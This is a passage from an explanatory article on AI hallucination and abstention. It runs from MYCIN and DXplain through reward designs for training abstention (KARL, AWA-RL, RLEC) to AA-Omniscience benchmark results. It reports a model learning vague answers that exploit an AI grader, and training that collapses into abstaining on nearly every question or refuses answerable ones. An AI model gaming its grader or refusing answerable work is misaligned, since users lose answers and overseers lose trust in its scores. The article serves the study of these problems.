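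Tetracycline does act against cholera bacteria, so MYCIN's advice is not a hallucination in the usual sense. But MYCIN presented it as a complete treatment, and a patient who received nothing else could die. McCarthy adds that a physician would presumably know to treat the diarrhoea, and that MYCIN did reasonably well when its user had common sense and understood the program's limits. Some specialists he asked thought it could be sold to physicians if someone kept it up to date, while others thought it was nowhere near usable because it didn't recognise its own limitations.

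### When "not found" means "no"

Some programs turn missing knowledge into a definite answer. Under the closed-world assumption, which the computer scientist Raymond Reiter set out in 1978, a program treats any statement it can't derive as false. This works well for an airline's timetable, which lists all the airline's flights, so if it shows no direct flight from Oslo to Lima, there isn't one. It works badly for a medical record, because a patient may have a penicillin allergy that the record doesn't mention.

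MYCIN usually did not treat a missing fact as false. If a physician answered UNKNOWN, the program skipped any rule that depended on that fact. But the top rule in the 1975 version ended with an "otherwise" clause, which reported that the patient needed no treatment if the program found no organism that required it. Conditions with a certainty of 0.2 or less counted as false, so an infection that the rules covered poorly could end in "no treatment needed", when "I don't know" would have been more accurate. The program also had a fixed list of bacteria. If the real cause was not on it, the program could only suggest a different organism or find none.

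The closed-world assumption would lead even the imaginary model described by Kalai and colleagues, which has only a calculator and a fixed database, to give false answers. The model would answer "no" instead of "I don't know" to any yes-or-no question its database didn't cover, and many of those answers would be false. So a program that never guesses can still make false statements if its designers assume that its knowledge is complete.

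### Brittleness and the cost of coverage

McCarthy calls expert systems "brittle" because they are hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually don't recognise their own limitations. Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum made this problem central to *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1991). They argue that an expert system, unlike a person, can't fall back on general knowledge or an analogy when it faces an unfamiliar problem. Lenat's favourite illustration was a skin disease program that is given a description of the reddish-brown spots on a rusty old car and diagnoses measles.

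The obvious remedy is to write more rules, which takes a lot of work. MYCIN had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978, and still covered only a small part of medicine. Each new rule could also affect the others. While Yu was writing the meningitis rules, his colleague Jan Aikins wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a rule without making the program worse. Aikins also expected specialists on the East Coast to disagree with Stanford's numbers.

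In 1984 Lenat started Cyc, a much larger attempt to solve the problem by writing down the everyday knowledge that people take for granted, such as that a dead patient can't take medicine. Lenat and Feigenbaum hoped that once people had entered enough of it by hand, the program could learn the rest by reading. Lenat estimated in 1986 that the task would take about 250,000 rules. The collection grew to tens of millions of rules and facts but did not produce general intelligence.

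Pretraining gives language models much wider coverage than expert systems had, without anyone writing rules, which is a large part of why language models displaced them. But MYCIN's developers could print every rule and see what was missing, while a language model's developers have to estimate its gaps by testing it, because they have no list of what it knows.

### DXplain against two language models

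Expert systems are still used in medicine. DXplain, which dates from 1984, lists possible diagnoses from a patient's findings. *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2025) tested it against ChatGPT and Gemini on 36 patient cases, with and without laboratory results. *Traditional AI better at diagnosis* (Becker's Hospital Review) gives the share of cases in which each system listed the correct diagnosis. The case counts in brackets are calculated from the percentages.

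| System | With laboratory results | Without laboratory results |
|---|---|---|
| DXplain | 72% (26 cases) | 56% (20 cases) |
| ChatGPT | 64% (23 cases) | 42% (15 cases) |
| Gemini | 58% (21 cases) | 39% (14 cases) |

DXplain came first both times, but with laboratory results it led ChatGPT by only three cases, and 36 cases are too few to rank the systems reliably. Some of the researchers were also from the laboratory that develops DXplain, and much stronger language models have appeared since. Still, the result shows that a system built on four decades of curated medical knowledge could compete with general-purpose chatbots not built for diagnosis.

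This score gives a system credit if the right diagnosis is on its list, however many wrong ones are also there, so it doesn't measure hallucination or abstention. That can be reasonable for a physician, who can use the list to choose further tests. It would be a poor way to judge a chatbot that gives a patient one confident answer.

Language models seem to be weak at keeping several possibilities open. In 2025, Rao and colleagues gave 29 standardised cases to 21 general-purpose models, as Fierce Healthcare reported in *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that the models were accurate on the final diagnosis but did worse at the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. MYCIN, by design, kept such a list for every infection.

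### Putting rules around a model

Mass General Brigham reports in *Traditional diagnostic decision support systems outperform generative AI* that the DXplain researchers think the best way forward is to pair their system with a language model. The model could read a physician's notes, which DXplain can't do well, and DXplain could suggest conditions that the model missed.

In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), Lenat and Gary Marcus argue that a language model produces plausible text but can't be trusted to reason, whereas a system like Cyc can show every step of an argument and the source of each fact. In a hybrid, the symbolic system could reject the model's false statements, supply it with true ones and explain the results. The model could suggest new rules, which would reduce the labour that held Cyc back.

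The paper proposes this combination but doesn't test it. Something has to translate the model's English into logic, and if a language model does this, it can make mistakes there too. Coverage is a larger problem, because the rules may neither prove nor contradict a statement. If the hybrid blocks such statements, it will refuse too often where it has few rules, and if it allows them, they go unverified. A hybrid therefore needs either broad rules or a narrow job that rules can do well, such as checking a prescription against a patient's recorded allergies.

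A gate can also work without any rules about the world. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested one that blocks an answer if its "support deficit" is above 0.55:

S = 1 − (A + P + C) / 3

A is how much three answers to the same question agree, P is how little the answer changes when the question is reworded, and C is the share of the answer's main words that appear in the supplied text. Hintsanen asked three OpenAI models 50 questions. Ten questions had an answer in the supplied text. For the other 40, the text lacked the answer or contradicted itself, and the right response was to abstain. The table shows hallucinations as a share of all 50 questions.

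| Model | No safeguard | Instruction to abstain | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

Hintsanen concludes that the two methods work best together, but the table only weakly supports this. For the two better models, the instruction alone did as well as the combination. For GPT-3.5-turbo, adding the gate removed one hallucination out of three. The gate had the advantage of blocking none of the ten answerable questions, while the instruction made GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstain on one.

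The gate failed mostly when two sources contradicted each other. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini picked one source and repeated its answer, and the gate let through seven of these ten answers. Their scores were at least 0.67 for agreement, 0.46 for stability and 0.26 for shared words. An answer with all three minimum scores would have a support deficit of 0.54, just below the limit. Matching the text lowers an answer's deficit, even if a second source contradicts it. Like MYCIN with the cholera patient, the gate approved an answer because it didn't measure what was wrong.

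A second test used 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, with no supporting text. All three models abstained on 98% to 100% of them with the gate, whereas GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on only 62% with the instruction alone. A gate can clearly help when a model follows instructions poorly. But Hintsanen counted every answer as a hallucination, even if it was true, and these questions have correct answers. With no text to match, C is zero, so an answer passes only if A and P add up to at least 1.35. That rule is sensible for a tool that should answer only from a supplied document, but it would block many correct answers in a general chatbot.

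## Training a model to say "I don't know"

A gate like Hintsanen's blocks answers after a model has written them. Developers can also train the model itself to abstain, usually by reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a question, a program scores each one, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Whether the model learns to abstain depends on how the program scores abstentions.

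### The hallucination tax

The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess never does worse than "I don't know". Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured the effect of this reward in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* by training four small open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and on 8% afterwards, although its prompts told it to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know.

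In one problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a board, starting with 1, and erases one of them. The remaining numbers average 35 7/17, so the erased number must be 7. The researchers deleted "starting with 1", which leaves many possible answers. A trained model assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward. With this mixture, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 85% of the unanswerable word problems instead of 8%, but its accuracy on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, was 85% instead of 90%. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, hardly changed until the share of unanswerable problems reached 30%.

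Abstention also rose from 9% to 99% on unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. That goes too far, because all the answerable questions in their tests were mathematical, and the model may also have started abstaining on factual questions it could answer. Abstaining on an answerable problem still earned no reward, so training gave the model no incentive to stop guessing when it couldn't solve one.

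### AbstentionBench and newer models

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others lack a necessary detail. For example, one asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but leaves out the dog's weight.

Larger models were barely better at abstaining. Llama 3.1 abstained about equally well with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help either. Raising the reasoning limit of the model s1.1 from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed level on one mathematics dataset and fell on another. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. Models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but then gave a definite answer.

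Successive versions of another model, Tülu 3, support the earlier finding that reasoning training weakens abstention. The model mostly got better at abstaining during training on example conversations and preferences, then got worse when developers rewarded correct solutions.

Later tests found partly similar results. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) tested several models on unanswerable questions, mostly from the same datasets. Qwen2.5 abstained on 9% of them with 3 billion weights, 47% with 7 billion and 57% with 32 billion. The far larger DeepSeek-V3 abstained on 58%, so abstention rose with size at first and then levelled off. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 abstained on 52%. In *DeclineCraft* (2026), GPT-OSS 120B attempted most of the questions labelled unanswerable without documents to consult, and got about 20% right.

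Reasoning training doesn't have to remove abstention. GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, abstained on more than half of SimpleQA. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models abstain better on tasks with missing details if training rewards them for reasoning efficiently. The ability may also survive in models that rarely use it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution but don't abstain. According to *AbstentionOPSD* (2026), a single example is enough to change when a reasoning model abstains, which suggests that the model already had some of the skill.

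### A reward with three outcomes

The obvious fix is to score a correct answer 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, as in the correctness threshold. TruthRL, a method that Wei and colleagues published in 2025, sets L at 1, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 50%. A fixed penalty trains a model for only one threshold, so a hospital that needs a 90% chance of a correct answer and a quiz app that needs only 20% would need separately trained models.

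The three-way reward can also make a model far too cautious. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, traced this to the way a common training algorithm, GRPO, compares responses. GRPO samples a group of responses to each question, often eight, and gives each an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose six of the eight responses in a group are wrong and two are abstentions. With L = 1, the average reward is −0.75, so each abstention has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong answer about −0.6. Early in training, groups like this greatly outnumber other groups that contain abstentions, so the model learns to abstain before it learns to answer better.

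### KARL step by step

KARL changes the reward according to whether the model seems able to answer the question. If at least one of the eight responses that GRPO samples is correct, a correct response earns +1, and both errors and abstentions earn −1. If none is correct, an abstention earns +1 and an error earns −1. Estimating the model's ability this way takes almost no extra compute, because GRPO samples the responses anyway, and the estimate is updated as the model improves.

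Training has two stages. In the first, half the questions use the ordinary right-or-wrong reward, under which a group of answers containing only errors and abstentions doesn't change the model. This lets accuracy grow. The other half use KARL's reward, so that the model doesn't stop abstaining. In the second stage, every question uses KARL's reward, which turns persistent errors into abstentions.

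Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 19,200 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The table shows the model's percentages on other questions from the same set, along with scores calculated from those percentages at two penalties.

| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Score per 100 questions, L = 1 | Score per 100 questions, L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt allows abstaining) | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −16.6 | −127.2 |
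| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% | +12.6 | −74.8 |
| Fixed three-way reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | +23.4 | +0.4 |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | +26.0 | −7.4 |

KARL cut errors by more than two thirds and slightly raised accuracy compared with the untrained model. The right-or-wrong reward raised accuracy much further, to 13.6 points above KARL's, but it also led to 27 points more errors than KARL. If a correct answer scores 1, KARL is therefore the better choice of the two when the penalty for an error is more than about 0.5. Above a penalty of 1.5, the fixed three-way reward does better than KARL, and at a penalty of 3, KARL scores worse than a model that always abstains.

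This leniency comes from KARL's test of whether a question is answerable, which requires only one correct answer in eight attempts. If the model is right one time in ten, the question has a 57% chance of passing, and KARL then penalizes abstaining as heavily as a wrong answer. That suits someone who can check the answers, but not a pharmacist who has to rely on them.

The method's results also depend on the training questions. When the researchers trained the model only on questions it already got right about 90% of the time, it abstained on 0.5% of the test questions and got 51% wrong, because training had almost never rewarded an abstention.

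### Measuring over-refusal

Gao and colleagues report how often the model abstained, but not how many of those abstentions were over-refusals. Liang and colleagues came closer by measuring the share of answerable questions on which a model abstains. This is an upper limit on over-refusal, since the model might have got some of those questions wrong. They trained Qwen2.5 3B first on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning, with about 30% unanswerable problems. The model lost a point for abstaining on an answerable problem, but scored 0 for a wrong answer.

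| Model | Answerable: correct | Answerable: abstained | Answerable: wrong | Unanswerable: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 32.4% | 9.4% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 22.4% | 68.1% |
| No cost for false abstention | 46.1% | 36.2% | 17.7% | 82.4% |
| No unanswerable problems in training | 67.5% | 0.5% | 32.0% | 4.4% |

Abstain-R1 abstains on far more unanswerable questions than the original model and on hardly any more answerable ones. But comparing it only with the original model again misses a loss in accuracy. A model trained without the unanswerable problems reached 67.5%, about 10 points higher than Abstain-R1.

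Prompting alone worked quite well. Given five worked examples, only one of them unanswerable, a model that had not been trained to abstain did so on 59.2% of unanswerable questions and 23.2% of answerable ones, though its accuracy was only 50.4%.

### Adjusting the reward to the question

A search agent, a model that looks things up over several steps, has an added incentive to give up early because abstaining takes much less work than searching. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained agents based on Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions that require combining information from several Wikipedia articles. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error, a reward of just 0.05 for abstaining made an agent with no prior search training abstain 99.9% of the time.

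Their method, AWA-RL, sets the payment separately for each question. An earlier version of the agent, which can't abstain, first attempts every training question, which gives an estimated success rate p. The base reward for abstaining is then

r = 1 − max(p, 0.05)^γ

where γ, the "courage factor", lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.2, which worked best, abstaining earns 0.02 on a question with a 90% success rate, 0.13 at 50% and 0.45 at 5% or below. During training, the program also lowers the reward if the agent abstains more often than these success rates predict, and raises it if the agent abstains less.

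Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when p is greater than r, which at this setting means above about 25%. A fixed abstention reward of 0.25 would have the same threshold, but AWA-RL creates a larger gap between the two rewards on both sides of it. At a 90% success rate, the expected reward for answering is 0.88 higher than for abstaining, compared with 0.65 under the fixed reward. At 5%, the reward for abstaining is 0.40 higher, compared with 0.20.

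For an agent already trained to search, the method lowered the error rate from about 44% to 28% and accuracy from 55.2% to 52.9%. A fixed reward of 0.2 produced nearly the same error rate but an accuracy of only 48.8%, so adjusting the reward for difficulty gave about 4 more correct answers per 100 questions.

Zhang and colleagues warn that this reward would teach models to abstain more often on questions about minority cultures and less widely spoken languages, because models tend to know less about these subjects and so have lower success rates on them.

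### When a model learns to abstain on everything

In some of Gao and colleagues' runs, the fixed three-way reward drove abstention to 100% and learning stopped. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model may not recover.

Suppose half the training questions are easy, with a 95% chance of a correct answer, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, answering an easy question gains 0.8 points on average and answering a hard one loses 2.6, so answering everything loses 0.9 points per question. The best policy is to answer only the easy half. But the model uses many of the same weights for both halves, so the quickest way to improve its average score is to become less likely to answer any question, easy or hard.

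If P is the probability of answering, the training signal that changes P is proportional to P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when P is 50% and about 0.01 when P is 1%. As the model stops answering, it also stops receiving the rewards it needs to learn which questions are worth answering. Developers normally add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, called a KL anchor, but its effect on P shrinks by the same factor.

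Anyone watching the training curve could miss the problem, because the run appears to be going well. The average reward rises from a negative number towards zero, which is the score for abstaining on every question.

Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with 500 questions it could answer. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering them fell from 100% to below 1%. Yet when the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control run that removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 100%. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, answering also collapsed within ten steps, but the model started answering again after more than 6,000.

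Their repair takes abstention out of training. The model always answers and also reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. The reward is

2Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term makes it best to report the true probability of being right. After training, a program replaces any answer whose confidence is below the chosen threshold with an abstention. The 2Y is necessary because, without it, a model with a 30% chance of being right would score 0.79 on average for an honest report, but 1 for a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. With it, the honest attempt scores 1.39 and the deliberate error still scores 1.

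This repair raised coverage (the share of questions answered after applying the threshold) from 47% to about 80% in the smaller model, and accuracy rose too. But the researchers used a small probe to read confidence from the model's hidden states, and did not test confidence stated in words. They also built the training mixtures so that answering everything would lose points. TruthRL didn't collapse, perhaps because its penalty was low or its questions were easier, so the danger of collapse is greatest with high penalties and hard questions.

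### Training for a stated confidence target

Kalai and colleagues want the prompt to state how sure a model should be before it answers, but Moon found that small models barely respond to such instructions. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained small models to follow these instructions. The prompt includes a target t, such as 0.9, and the rewards are 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1 − t) for an error. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the chance of being right exceeds t.

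Wu and colleagues had already tried this reward, and their model behaved the same way whatever the target. A paper by He and colleagues attributes this to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Take a group with four errors and four abstentions. An error scores −1 at a target of 0.5 and −9 at a target of 0.9, but after the division each error has an advantage of −1 and each abstention +1 in both cases, so the size of the penalty no longer matters. Che and colleagues found a related effect, in which GRPO trains towards a threshold of 50% once answers become rare, whatever penalty the developer chose.

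The method, RLEC, omits the division. This restores the difference between targets, but a few questions with high targets can then dominate training, because the penalty grows without limit as t approaches 1. RLEC therefore multiplies all three rewards by (1 − t)^b and raises b gradually from 0 to 1 during training. By the end, at a target of 0.9, the reward is 0.1 for a correct answer and −0.9 for an error. Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number doesn't change the threshold.

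Raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the average abstention rate of a model with 4 billion weights from 19% to 49% across eight benchmarks. The share of its answers that were correct rose from 68% to 81%, still well short of 90%.

The average also combines very different results across subjects. A 30-billion-weight version got 27% of the problems in the AIME mathematics competition right when it had to answer, yet it met essentially every accuracy target up to 0.9 by abstaining on the others. On SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, it got 8% right when it had to answer, and its accuracy averaged 37 percentage points below the target. The method worked well for problems the model could work through, and poorly for obscure facts, where hallucination is hardest for a user to spot.

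It is also unclear whether stating a target works better than having the model report its confidence and applying a threshold afterwards. In the same tests, a confidence-reporting method called RLCR balanced right and wrong answers better than RLEC at 4 billion weights, but RLEC did better at 30 billion.

### What a stricter threshold costs in 100 questions

Even a perfectly calibrated model loses some correct answers when it requires more confidence before answering. For example, a model might have a 95% chance of being right on 40 out of 100 questions, 80% on 20, 60% on 20 and 20% on the last 20. The table shows what happens if it answers only when its confidence is above a given threshold.

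| Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score, L = 1 | Score, L = 3 | Score, L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70 | 30 | 0 | 40 | −20 | −200 |
| 50% | 66 | 14 | 20 | **52** | 24 | −60 |
| 75% | 54 | 6 | 40 | 48 | **36** | 0 |
| 90% | 38 | 2 | 60 | 36 | 32 | **20** |

Raising the threshold from 0% to 50% removes 16 errors and loses only 4 correct answers. Raising it to 75% removes 8 more errors but loses 12 more correct answers, and raising it to 90% removes another 4 errors and loses another 16 correct answers. At the 90% threshold, 32 of the 60 abstentions are over-refusals. Better calibration would not prevent these, because the model cannot tell which answers within each group would have been right. This many over-refusals is reasonable if the penalty for an error is 9 points, but not if it is 1 point.

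He and colleagues saw the same pattern on AIME problems. Raising a low target removed many wrong answers and almost no correct ones, while higher targets removed more correct answers.

### Would users put up with it?

Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, argued in *The Conversation* in September 2025 that users would quickly abandon a chatbot that said "I don't know" to 30% of their questions. Xing added that estimating uncertainty takes extra computation, which would be hard to afford in a cheap consumer service.

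The objection about computation is the weaker of the two. Asking a model the same question several times multiplies the computation needed for an answer, but training can move most of that work to the developer. KARL reuses responses that GRPO samples anyway, and RLEC abstains without a second call to the model. AWA-RL needs one extra pass over its training questions. Abstain-R1's responses even became shorter during training.

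It is harder to judge whether users would leave, because none of these training studies tested their models on users. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people medical questions and answers from an imaginary AI search engine. When the answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people trusted the system less and agreed with it less often, but their final answers were more accurate. So a company whose model expresses uncertainty may well lose some trust, even though its users benefit. The experiment didn't test whether people would stop using such a system, or how they would react to an outright "I don't know".

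The 30% figure can also vary with the questions a cautious model is asked. The KARL version of Llama abstained on 41% of Natural Questions, 24% of an easier trivia set and 9% of school science questions. A company could also set a low threshold for casual questions and a high one for drug doses.

A model can often do better than saying "I don't know". It could tell the dog's owner that the dose is 5 mg per kilogram of body weight, or ask for the dog's weight. AbstentionBench counts such partial answers and caveats as abstentions, so a model with a high abstention score can still be helpful. But *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) notes that the benchmark sorts questions into only two classes, answerable and unanswerable. Many real questions are partly answerable.

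Hedged answers are difficult to reward. Gao and colleagues found that when a language model did all the grading, training produced vague responses that could pass as correct if they contained the right answer and as abstentions if they didn't. The team now first searches each response for phrases such as "I don't know" and counts any response that contains one as an abstention. This stops the model from exploiting the grader in this way, but it also gives no credit for a useful guess with an honest warning.

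An abstention is easier to check when it says what information is missing. On an unanswerable problem, Abstain-R1 receives a reward of 0.3 for abstaining and another 0.7 if it correctly identifies the gap. For example, if a problem asks for x² + y but never defines y, the response should say that y is undefined. The model abstained and correctly explained why on 0.6% of unanswerable questions before training and 55.1% after. This helps when the user can supply the missing detail. A user who asks for Adam Kalai's birthday can't, so the model can only look it up or abstain.

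## The AA-Omniscience test: accuracy against hallucination in current models

Most of the training studies above used small open models. AA-Omniscience measures the balance of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions in large commercial models. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, launched it in November 2025 and replaced it with version 1.1 in October 2026.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe the first version in *AA-Omniscience*. It had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and reworded or dropped ambiguous ones. For example, many cases have addressed "remoteness of damage in contract law", so the agent narrowed that question to a 2020 Privy Council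 case. The researchers also tested models from many laboratories on the questions and used the results to keep the set difficult.

The models get no documents, web search or other tools. The prompt tells them that they should answer only if they are confident, and that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. Another language model then grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, while "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

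### Three scores from the same answers

If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and unattempted questions, the three main scores are

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The net score deducts one point for an error, so answering raises a model's expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be correct. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. A rate of 50% therefore doesn't mean that half of the model's answers are false.

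In December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy (79%) and the highest net score (67) on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The net score is accuracy minus the error rate, so the model answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. It failed to answer 21% of the questions correctly, and the hallucination rate is the share of those that it answered wrongly, which is 12 out of 21, or about 57%.

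Claude 4.5 Haiku, a much smaller model, had a hallucination rate of 26% on the first version, the lowest at launch. But its accuracy was only 16%, so it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly (26% of the 84% it didn't get right). Its error rate was nearly twice Fable 5.2's, even though its hallucination rate was less than half as high. The error rate should matter more to someone who relies on a model's answers, but Artificial Analysis doesn't use it as a headline score.

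The denominator also distorts the company's overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% in this index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. With 79 correct answers, 12 errors and 9 other replies per 100 questions, Fable 5.2 earns 7.90 points for accuracy and 2.14 for avoiding hallucination, or 10.04 in total. If it turned one abstention into a correct answer, its accuracy points would rise to 8.00, but its hallucination rate would rise to 12 out of 20, or 60%. Its total would then fall to 10.00, even though it made no more errors. The net score doesn't penalize a model for replacing an abstention with a correct answer.

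### Which model is better depends on the penalty

Google's Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rates. In December, Gemini 4 Argon at its high reasoning setting and Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting both had a rate of 4%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Carbon at its high setting had a hallucination rate of 11% and an accuracy of 58%, compared with 48% accuracy for Argon.

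The table shows results on version 1.1. The error rates, the scores at penalties of 3 and 9, Fable 5.2's hallucination rate and Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy are approximate because they are calculated from rounded published figures.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score (L = 1) | Score, L = 3 | Score, L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | 12% | 57% | **67** | 43 | −29 |
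| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65% | 17% | 50% | 48 | 14 | −88 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 4.5% | 11% | 54 | **44.5** | 17.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 2% | 4% | 46 | 42 | **30** |

Carbon overtakes Fable 5.2 when 79 − 12L equals 58 − 4.5L, at a penalty of 2.8, or a correctness threshold of about 74%. Rounding could move this penalty by about 0.4 either way. Argon overtakes Fable 5.2 at a penalty of about 3.1 and overtakes Carbon at roughly 4, which corresponds to a threshold of 80%. Above a penalty of about 6.6, Fable 5.2 would score below zero, worse than a model that always abstains, whereas Argon's score stays positive up to a penalty of about 24.

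Opus 5.5 gives fewer correct answers and more wrong answers than Fable 5.2, so it is never the best choice in this table, even though its hallucination rate is lower.

So Fable 5.2 suits a user who can tolerate some errors to get many more answers, and Argon suits one who can't check the answers and would be harmed by a false one. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which announced the test, similarly distinguishes facts, which a model should never make up, from work such as coding new features, where failed attempts can still be useful.

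These comparisons treat each model's caution as fixed. All the models received the same instruction to answer only if confident. The large models that Kalai and colleagues tested generally abstained more when the prompt stated a penalty of 9 for a wrong answer, and Fable 5.2 might do the same.

### How much does Argon hold back?

Argon's accuracy of 48% could mean that it can answer only about half of the questions correctly, or that it could answer more but abstains too often. AA-Omniscience can't distinguish these possibilities because it doesn't measure over-refusal. A second run requiring the model to answer every question would help, as it did for GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA.

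A comparison with Google's previous large model gives a rough idea of how many correct answers Argon loses by abstaining. Argon's accuracy on the first version of the test was 50%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) notes that this was 5 percentage points below that of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Argon's error rate was about 7.5%, against about 22% for the older model. If the two models have about the same knowledge, abstaining more often lost Argon 5 correct answers per 100 questions and avoided about 14 wrong ones. That would be worthwhile at any penalty above about 0.35 per wrong answer. If Argon has more knowledge than its predecessor, as newer models usually do, it is losing more than 5 correct answers per 100 questions.

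Google does not appear to have explained how it trained Gemini 4 to abstain. It may have used a reward with three outcomes, a confidence threshold outside the model, or something else, and the scores fit any of these.

### From three positive scores to 67

When the test launched in November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero: Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. The other 33 all gave more wrong answers than right ones. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that abstained on every question would have scored 0 and come fourth.

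The table shows results for some leading models on the first version of the test. The April 2026 figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, and some numbers are calculated from the others.

| Date | Model | Accuracy | Error rate | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 48% | 5 |
| November 2025 | GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
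| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 22% | 49% | 33 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57% | 37% | 86% | 20 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (max) | 63% | 19% | 51% | 43 |
| September 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 50% | 7.5% | 15% | 42 |

GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model in April 2026, but it nearly always guessed when it didn't know the answer. Its hallucination rate was higher than GPT-5's, even though its share of wrong answers was 12 percentage points lower. The rate rose because GPT-5.5 abstained or gave a partial answer on only about 6% of the questions, compared with 12% for GPT-5.

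GPT-6 Astra's accuracy was only 6 points higher than GPT-5.5's, but its error rate was about half as high, because it abstained or gave a partial answer on about 18% of the questions. Argon did so much more often and reached almost the same net score as Astra, although its accuracy was 13 points lower.

The best net score on the first version rose from 5 to 43 in ten months. Models learned more facts and became more willing to abstain. Kalai and colleagues hoped penalties would encourage models to abstain, but we can't tell from the scores whether penalties made them more willing to do so.

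### Why version 1.1 needs its own record

Fable 5.2 scored 67 in December on version 1.1 of the test, so its score doesn't continue this series. For that version, Artificial Analysis cut the test from 6,000 questions to 3,000. It removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, added new ones, and revised some that were ambiguous or contained errors. The company warns that scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable, and most models score lower on the new one.

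Argon's net score rose from 42 to 46 because its hallucination rate fell from 15% to 4%, even though its accuracy fell from 50% to 48%. GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate barely changed, from 51% to 50%.

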